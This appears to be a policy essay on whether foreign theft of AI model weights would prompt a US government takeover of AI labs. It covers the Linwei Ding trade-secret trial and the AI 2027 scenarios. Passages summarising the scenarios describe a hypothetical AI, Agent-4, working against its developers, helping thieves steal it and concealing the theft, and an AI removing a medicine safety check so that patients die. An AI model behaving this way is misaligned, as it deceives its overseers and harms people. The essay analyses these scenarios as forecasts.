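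His favourite precedent for the coming project, the Manhattan Project, supports the same conclusion. In his telling, it began after scientists became convinced that a bomb was possible, not because of spying. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay on nationalization lists four developments that could move Washington towards a takeover: a dangerous new capability, an advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on private models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Theft is not on the list, though a successful theft could produce the geopolitical shock.

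Critics first questioned Aschenbrenner's timetable. Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny. The rest of the argument is less urgent if AGI is not expected soon, since the government would have years to try milder measures. Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far been more accurate than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checked them up to 21 May 2026, found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined were correct or on course. The labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, though his deadline for the project had not yet passed.

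### Would a takeover protect the models?

In April 2025, Harris and Harris published the fullest evidence of weak security at the labs, based on a year's work and more than 100 interviews. They judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws at the company. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. He said that managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. OpenAI staff gave further accounts of weak security in autumn 2026.

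These serious allegations come mostly from anonymous sources, in a report with many passages blacked out. People with intelligence experience judged that China is inside every lab, but the published text does not document the break-ins. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told the brothers that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Either the insiders were wrong, which would make them unreliable sources on how much China had taken, or weights had already been stolen several times without provoking a takeover, presumably because nobody could prove the thefts or wanted to disclose them.

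Even if the labs' security is this weak, a government cannot recall stolen weights by taking over a lab. It could protect only the next model, and it might fail to do that. On the timetable the brothers' expert gave, a government that seized a lab the day after a theft would need at least 18 months to reach SL4. Meanwhile, it would be training new models in much the same buildings with much the same staff.

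Harris and Harris accept part of this. They advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have today, but call that a bad reason to give away the next ones. They add that if the United States had more chips than the thief, it could get more out of a stolen model. Both replies are reasonable for a model that helps its owner only while it is new, but weaker for the case that worried Aschenbrenner most, in which China steals a model that can do AI research by itself and uses it to build successors. For this reason he wanted the government to step in a couple of years early, and warned that if it intervened late, the secrets and weights would already have been stolen. His argument is therefore a better case for acting before a theft than after one. The forecast that theft would bring the state in could still be right, since Congress tightened the rules after the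 spy scandals of 1946 and 1999 even though it could not recover what the spies had taken.

Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs spied from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, took a large number of classified files from the National Security Agency and gave them to journalists. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had stolen its personnel records, including about 22 million security clearance files. Aschenbrenner himself lists this theft among the feats of foreign spies. Hackaday (2026) reported that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found a breach in a system they used to analyse public information. People familiar with the investigation said early signs pointed to China, but no official had named a culprit.

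Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, but argues that it still has powers and expertise that no company has. The breaches of 2015 and 2026 are weak evidence against him, because they affected unclassified systems and a government project would keep its models on classified ones. The cases of Fuchs and Snowden are stronger evidence, because both men had passed the security checks that a takeover would bring to the labs.

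State control would probably protect weights better than algorithmic secrets. A guarded, isolated network can stop terabytes from leaving, but not an idea that one expert can explain to another in ten minutes. Vetting might even spread some secrets. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and anyone who failed the vetting would leave knowing the lab's secrets. Aschenbrenner proposes dividing the work so that only a few dozen people know the details of each breakthrough. That would limit what one spy could take but slow research.

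Opponents of nationalization think it would slow AI development severely. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that innovation would stagnate. Aschenbrenner thought slower work was worth accepting because a country that works at 90 per cent of full speed and keeps its discoveries ends up further ahead than one that works at full speed and loses them all. His reasoning holds if the choice is between keeping everything and losing everything. Harris and Harris warn that heavy security could make the United States lose its lead just as surely as theft would.

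Binding security rules might provide most of the protection without a takeover. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposed rules that get stricter as models get more dangerous. For the most dangerous models, he wanted government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He thought a full Manhattan Project might not be necessary. His plan belongs at the third degree of state control, though some measures approach the fourth.

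Much of the case for a takeover also supports rules of this kind. Aschenbrenner describes lab security as a tragedy of the commons, in which no company will accept delays that its competitors avoid. A rule that binds every lab removes that problem. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company neglected security because it expected only a light penalty, and heavy fines could change that expectation. The threat of prison does not require state ownership either, since the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act also bind private individuals.

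The reply is that rules set a minimum, while foreign spies keep improving. A regulator would have to describe in advance what a lab must do, and intelligence agencies may be unwilling to publish the attacks they know about. Harris and Harris argue that only those agencies, with help from private experts, can estimate the threat, and they want the agencies involved in designing the data centres and the chips. This requires close cooperation, but not government ownership. The brothers leave open whether the government should nationalize the labs, hire them as contractors or offer them incentives, and many of their recommendations, such as regular warnings about foreign threats and security tests by the National Security Agency, would work if the labs stayed private. A takeover has a clearer advantage when security requires a lab to stop work for months while its rivals continue, because a government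 that runs the whole project can order the pause and pay for it.

### The 2024 memorandum and the rule on exporting weights

The Biden administration chose milder measures. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made foreign operations against the American AI industry a high priority for intelligence collection. He also told agencies to give developers timely information about threats from hackers and spies, and to look for weak points in the AI supply chain. The memorandum offered the labs help but imposed no security rules on them, which places it at the second degree of state control. It seems to have had little effect at first. Six months later Harris and Harris found that the labs were still not receiving regular intelligence about threats, and recommended that the government start providing it.

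The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in November 2024, when it urged Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The commission can only advise, and Congress did not set up the project.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first export rule to cover model weights. Most of the public argument concerned its limits on chips. Some countries that were not close allies could import no more than 50,000 advanced processors, though Harris and Harris noted that orders of fewer than 1,700 did not count towards the cap. The weight controls applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold in a little over three months.

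A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad. Firms based in the United States and certain allied countries were exempt if they met security standards for storing the weights. This was a binding rule, at the third degree, and it addressed theft directly, because a copy in a poorly guarded foreign data centre is easier to steal than one at home. But because the rule covered what companies sent out of the country, it did little to protect weights on American servers from a spy inside the lab.

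In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The rescission would include the security conditions, which the previous administration had written when no theft of model weights by a foreign state was publicly known.

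Congress was meanwhile considering a more modest bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. As Arnold describes it, the bill would have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI systems from theft and sabotage. Arnold wanted mandatory rules but supported the bill as a first step.

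## The Google engineer case, 2022 to 2026

In March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, a grand jury in San Francisco indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computers. The case went to trial, so both sides argued over the evidence in public, which never happened with the 2023 break-in at OpenAI or the thefts that lab insiders described to Harris and Harris. Prosecutors eventually claimed that Ding had stolen for the benefit of the Chinese state, and the jury agreed, but the judge did not.

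### How Ding copied the files

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that helps graphics processors run AI tasks in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying them on 21 May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google logged file transfers and had a system for catching suspicious ones, but his method helped him evade it. He continued until 2 May 2023, though the charges cover only the uploads up to 17 April.

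Less than a month after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that aimed to speed up machine learning on graphics processors. Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings there to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

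Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at a Beijing conference held by MiraclePlus, a programme that invests in start-ups. A company document he circulated that week mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

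Google first caught the engineer in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the files he had taken earlier. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded those earlier files to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By then he had probably booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

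Around 29 December Google learned about the conference, searched Ding's network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was abroad. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

The main theft went unnoticed for about 19 months at a company with far more security staff than most AI developers. Ding then more or less exposed himself by uploading from China and presenting a rival company in public, which a trained intelligence officer would probably not have done.

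### Chip and data-centre secrets, but no weights

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of hardware and the software that runs it:

- Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Ding took specifications of the chips, designs for the machines built around them, and design documents for the software that divides work among them.
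- Graphics processors, which Google buys from another company. The documents described Google's custom machines for holding these chips and the software that connects them.
- The SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Ding took the specifications of a Google chip on the card and design documents for its software.

The estimate of how much he took grew during the case. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files, and the 2025 version counted more than 1,000. By the end of the trial, the government's count was 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of these documents contained trade secrets.

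None of the seven categories includes model weights. The documents are closer to algorithmic secrets because they explain how to run models better, but they are more about the computer than the training method. They were still valuable. Prosecutors told the jury that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A Chinese company copying a TPU would still have needed a factory able to make it, whereas stolen weights would run on chips China already has.

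Nobody appears to have used the documents to build anything. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. His lawyers later said Zhisuan was defunct.

### From theft to economic espionage

The 2024 indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and did not mention espionage. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with a fourteen-count indictment, which had one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

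The two offences differ mainly in whom the thief means to help. For theft, prosecutors must prove that he meant someone other than the owner to profit, and that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must prove that he intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents, or a "foreign instrumentality", such as a company that the government controls. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison per count and a fine of up to $5 million, compared with ten years and $250,000 for theft.

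Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the law requires no such involvement despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. An engineer who has never met a Chinese official can therefore commit economic espionage if he steals secrets intending to help the Chinese government. Chhabria was still uneasy about the prosecution. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

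Prosecutors could not point to an intelligence officer directing Ding, so they relied on his own business plans. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies promoting AI. The next month he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from December listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and work with them on custom chips.

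The defence argued that Ding had taken notes to remember his own work, and that starting a business in China was no crime. His lawyers also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. The law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published part of the information in patents. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Google limited access to employees whose work required it.

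The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial and three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice announced it as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, and a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described the theft in nearly the same words. Both claims went beyond the verdict, because the jury had to decide whether Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state and could convict him without finding that he worked for it.

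### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

The espionage verdict lasted less than seven months. It was weak because Ding had uploaded the documents by spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers dated from September to December of that year. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state as early as May 2022 and later carried out that plan.

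Prosecutors also relied on the downloads of December 2023, since by then Ding was clearly courting the state. They argued that the downloads were part of the same crime. But Chhabria doubted that moving copies Ding had already stolen could count as stealing the documents. He added that prosecutors had never presented the downloads to the jury as a separate theft.

In June 2026 the judge upheld the seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding planned to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).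 By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The ruling leaves open whether the Chinese state would have gained from Ding's business if it had succeeded. The state probably would have gained, as a customer. The lawyers Adams and Brown write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of this kind. If Ding had written his talent-programme application before he copied the files, the espionage counts might well have survived.

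Even then, the case would not have shown that China ordered the theft. A founder who steals designs to win government contracts is pursuing his own profit, and the threat of prison may deter him. An intelligence service can recruit another employee when the first is caught, and it does not have to expose itself by seeking investors. Officials would have a much stronger reason to take charge of a lab's security if they believed such a service was working inside it than if they had caught one dishonest employee.

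The distinction is less clear in China than in the United States, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. Secrets that reach a private Chinese firm may end up with the state, whatever the thief intended. In this case, however, prosecutors did not show that the secrets had reached anyone but Ding.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage verdict, which an appeals court could do without a new trial because the jury had already convicted him. Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according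 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Penalties for the thief and his backers

On 19 October 2026, despite the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's associates: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from early 2023. The department had first applied the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, a finding that did not depend on whether Ding had meant to help Beijing.

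The sanctions matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, which had already collapsed. MiraclePlus has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, and the sanctions may freeze its American assets and restrict its banking. It denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but prosecutors say that Ding signed over seven per cent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

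All of this falls under the first degree of state control. It resembles the treatment of Fujian Jinhua, which was on the Entity List for years before a court acquitted it. In both cases the executive branch could punish a Chinese company without proving espionage to a judge.

The government may have given up one of its tools for pursuing such thefts. The Justice Department's announcement of the 2025 charges, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, credited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with coordinating the action. The Justice and Commerce Departments created this joint team in 2023 to keep advanced technology away from hostile states, but have since reportedly disbanded it. If so, they did it while the country's most prominent AI theft case was still before the courts, which may suggest that the case had not alarmed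 them.

The case does not appear to have created new obligations for Google or led to any federal security rule for it or the other labs. Prosecutors did not charge Google, which said it had cooperated with them, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), and the Justice Department praised the company as a partner. Even the export framework of January 2025 would not have applied to chip documents that an employee copied inside the United States.

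The trial did raise a question that could have led to such rules. If 160,000 people could open some of Google's secrets, a regulator might reasonably ask why. But Ding's lawyers raised the point to argue that the documents were not secrets, and prosecutors had to defend Google's security to convict him. A criminal trial is a poor starting point for tighter control of the victim because it gives the government a reason to present the victim as careful.

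The government may play an even smaller part when an insider's next employer is American. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in a federal court in California, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before he took a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The complaint concerned a leading model's technology, which is arguably closer to an AI company's most valuable secrets than Ding's documents about data centres. But the alleged theft was for the benefit of an American competitor, not a foreign adversary, and xAI relied on a civil suit to protect its secrets.

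### Attribution as the missing condition

The Ding case only partly met the first of the five conditions for a takeover. Ding obtained secrets that mattered to Google, but no weights, and there is no sign that a foreign state received the secrets. Google did notice the theft, though it took 19 months.

Four years and three months after the first upload, prosecutors still could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, even with an FBI investigation, his devices and a full trial. A president would not need to wait for a verdict, because officials can act on intelligence that would not convince a court. But in a public case like this one, a lab that opposed a takeover could point to the acquittal.

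Attribution was probably not the only obstacle to an emergency response. Between January and August 2026, the economic espionage verdict against Ding stood and the FBI was saying publicly that he had stolen for China, yet the government still treated the theft of chip designs as a crime for the courts rather than an emergency. It might respond differently to the theft of a finished model.

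## April 2025: a theft scenario worked through step by step

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027. Unlike Google in the Ding case, the lab notices the theft at once, and officials quickly recognize that a foreign state was behind it, so the scenario can describe how a president responds.

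Kokotajlo's group intended the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on feedback from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such events, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, dismisses it as fiction and notes that one of its creators has since pushed the timetable back. The scenario cannot show what a government would do, but it does show that a group that took weight theft very seriously did not expect the government to respond by taking over the lab.

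### Why China steals the model

The American lab in the story is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By early 2026 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that speeds up its algorithmic research by 50 per cent. A year earlier, the most damaging thing a spy could have stolen was OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but with a copy of Agent-1 China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent.

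In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese leadership responds by nationalizing AI research. This is the first government takeover in the scenario, and it happens because China is behind, not because anyone has stolen from it. Companies begin to share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, with a huge new data centre at the country's largest nuclear plant.

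China's intelligence agencies already steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets routinely. Stealing the weights is harder, and the agencies expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 now, but they decide to wait for a better model, at the risk of being unable to steal it. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and decides not to release the model. China has spies inside the company, and its leaders order the theft in February.

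The fictional Chinese leaders already know what Agent-2 can do, and they want to use it for research that will help them build its successors. Lohn described a different motive, curiosity about a withheld model.

OpenBrain's defences have reached about SL3, which is too low to stop a determined state. Early one morning, an AI system monitoring the company's network flags an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. Such a quick discovery is more plausible than the Google case might suggest, because a file of several terabytes is much easier to notice than notes pasted into an application. OpenBrain also has a reason to be more open than OpenAI was in 2023, since it has a Defense Department contract and wants to stay on good terms with the president.

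### What the White House does and what it rejects

By the time of the theft, the president has considered nationalizing OpenBrain and put the idea aside. Earlier in February, the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Officials care most about its hacking. It is only slightly worse at this than the best humans, and thousands of copies can hack at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One cabinet member suggests nationalization, others call it premature, and a staff member writes a memo setting out the options. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

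A demonstration of what the model can do leads the president to consider nationalization before China has stolen anything. The theft then makes the new security requirements look inadequate. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into an isolated, heavily guarded complex. The United States and China both reposition forces around Taiwan.

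On the scale of state control, the cyberattacks are a first-degree response (a penalty on the thief), and the presence of officials at OpenBrain is a fourth-degree response. OpenBrain's managers still decide what to build, and the company builds Agent-3 in March.

Further security measures follow over the next six months. By May the defence contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some staff who worry about AI safety. One spy gets through the vetting. In August the White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees, which finally exposes him. These measures are intrusive, but they limit access to the models and the secrets behind them without directing OpenBrain's research.

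The scenario doesn't directly explain why the theft does not lead to a takeover, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes on their choices suggest most of an explanation. OpenBrain cooperates because it regards the executive branch as the only body able to stop it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. The company also wants favours from the White House, such as help with security, less red tape, and protection from state laws. Because OpenBrain cooperates, the president can get what he wants by amending a contract and has little need to seize the company.

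Seizure would also be difficult. The White House later considers taking data centres from other AI companies. According to the same notes, doing this against the will of their chief executives would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". Seizing OpenBrain would hardly be easier, since it has more friends in the administration than its rivals do.

A takeover would also have done little to solve the most urgent problem. After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections but leaves the fast links between its training data centres open, under closer monitoring, because slowing them would hold back research too much. A government running the lab would face the same choice and, if it feared losing the race, would probably make the same decision.

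The first of these reasons is the most fragile because it depends on the lab obeying the president and the president trusting the lab. If the lab had hidden the theft or refused to let the officials in, the president would have had to choose between backing down and using force.

### What brings closer control

The next large step comes eight months after the theft, in October 2027, when someone leaks an internal memo to *The New York Times*. The memo warns that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, may be working against the people who made it. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already uneasy about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, amends the contract again to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. It considers replacing the chief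 executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

The scenario gives three motives for the committee: fear that the AI is out of control, fear of so much power in one company, and ordinary worries such as job losses. The theft is not among them. The group's own summary of *AI 2027* also separates the two, describing the theft as prompting more government involvement and adding that the government "separately" wants more control over OpenBrain.

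The committee falls between the fourth and fifth degrees of state control because officials help manage the company, but the government holds only some of the seats. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes six to four to slow the lab's research.

The clearest takeover comes a month later in the same ending, and it falls on the rivals of OpenBrain, the lab that China robbed. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. *AI 2027* calls this "soft nationalization", although for the five companies it reaches the fifth degree, because the state decides to end their projects. Their leaders agree in return for concessions,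 including a place in the enlarged project. The president wants to protect the American lead, which has shrunk because OpenBrain replaced Agent-4 with a safer but less capable model.

The theft contributes to this outcome indirectly, by narrowing OpenBrain's lead, and hardly at all by discrediting the company for losing the model. DeepCent is six months behind before the theft and two months behind by August 2027. If the lead had been larger, the president might have let OpenBrain slow down without taking anyone's computers.

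*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the original scenario, follows this indirect route further. In the new scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors that are only a month behind. China again steals Agent-2, and the White House again sends military and intelligence staff, this time to all three companies. Then four hospital patients die because an AI system removed a safety check from the software that dispenses their medicine. After the deaths, more federal overseers are placed in the companies, and Congress, which had not acted after the theft, passes a law requiring the companies to hand over model weights for national security tests.

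Later in the new scenario, China steals Agent-4 too, and nobody in the United States notices because Agent-4 helps the thieves and hides the theft. American intelligence learns only that DeepCent suddenly has a far better model. The president concludes that the country has fallen behind and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor whose model seems more trustworthy. This theft does lead to something close to a takeover of OpenBrain, although the officials who order it don't know about the theft.

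### Sabotage, speed, a deal or silence

Both scenarios combine several responses, and a real government could choose others. The fullest case for sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month before *AI 2027*. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project first, by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. Since such projects are easy to damage, each state can deter the others from trying to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other, and believe that it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would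 provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside them.

Hendrycks and colleagues' theory does not fit a theft well. It justifies sabotage against a state that is seeking dominance, but a state that steals its rival's model is usually trying to catch up. Beijing could even claim that the theft had restored the balance. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss protecting weights mainly as a way to keep dangerous models from terrorists and small rogue states. Their argument for sabotage would apply more clearly if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, since the thief might then overtake its victim. Sabotage could not erase every copy of the model, but it could disrupt the computers running them.

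Whether sabotage would work depends on which side is better at hacking. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, estimates that American attacks would slow DeepCent by 3 per cent in April 2027, two months after the theft, and by 10 per cent in August. The estimate reaches 40 per cent only in December, when OpenBrain's AI is far superior at hacking. Ten people at a security workshop similarly estimated that the United States could gain an extra month's lead within three months only if its AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those China's AI could manage. Sabotage is therefore most attractive to a state with a large lead in AI hacking and a rival that has not yet isolated its data centres. The victim loses much of that lead if the thief has just copied its best hacking model.

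Hendrycks and colleagues also provide an argument against a takeover. They reject the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals would see it as a bid for control of the world, could easily watch the site by satellite, and could attack it before it succeeded. A president who gathered the labs' chips and researchers in one place after a theft might create such a target. In *AI 2027*, however, the centralized Chinese project is harder for hackers to damage because it is in one isolated place, so concentration seems to protect against hackers while increasing exposure to missiles.

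Another possible response is to make the stolen model obsolete by developing better ones faster. OpenBrain does this in the scenario, and it works for a while. By August 2027 DeepCent is using the stolen Agent-2 but progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because all of China has about 10 per cent of the world's computing power and OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. This response suits a victim that has many more chips than the thief and a better model almost ready. It is less attractive if the thief can steal the next model too, or if the developer does not trust its own systems. In the scenario, officials and managers keep using Agent-4 despite the warnings because DeepCent is close behind.

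A theft could also lead to a deal. By August 2027 China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because officials in Washington would rather extend their lead. A government is more likely to negotiate if it doubts that it will stay ahead, or if both sides fear losing control of their AI. In the 2026 scenario, the United States considers a joint pause with China only after finding that its own best model is probably working against it. Verification is the main obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues think a pause would be "toothless" without it, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector who finds one must still work out what its chips are doing. The theft would make trust harder to build, though a victim that has lost its lead may have more reason to bargain.

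AI Futures Project has since moved towards slowing AI development. In July 2026, Axios reported that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of merging every lab into one.

A government may keep a theft secret when revealing it would expose how it knows, as the United States did in 1946 to protect its codebreaking. An agency with a source inside Chinese intelligence would have the same motive. Secrecy also avoids public pressure on officials to retaliate, and avoids alarming the lab's customers and investors. It does more harm when other labs have the same weaknesses, since nobody warns them. A president could still take strong measures in private, such as placing officials inside a lab without telling the public why, so the absence of an announcement would not prove that the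 theft had no effect.

### What security specialists expected

Dean supported his estimates with polls from two workshops run by FAR.Labs, a research workspace in Berkeley. The first took place in November 2024, during a session on planning for AI security scenarios, and 27 people answered. Their replies show little confidence in private security:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
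| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

Most participants disagreed with the third statement, even though it assumed a budget of more than $100 billion. Their disagreement, like the timetable from Harris and Harris's expert, suggests that a takeover would not secure a lab quickly.

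The second poll, held online in January 2025, had only ten participants, but it asked for probabilities. They gave a 46.9 per cent chance that the US government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. They also considered a case in which the government learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. They gave a 32.8 per cent chance that the government would then intervene urgently and bring security up to SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 15 per cent that the government would discover a theft quickly, intervene urgently and reach SL5 within six months. This is only a rough guide, because the second question did not assume a quick discovery.

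Dean raised the chance of discovery slightly for the scenario because officials would already be watching the leading lab closely. He also allowed a year to reach SL5. In his account, the government steps in to "help" the company because of both the theft and the growing value of its models.

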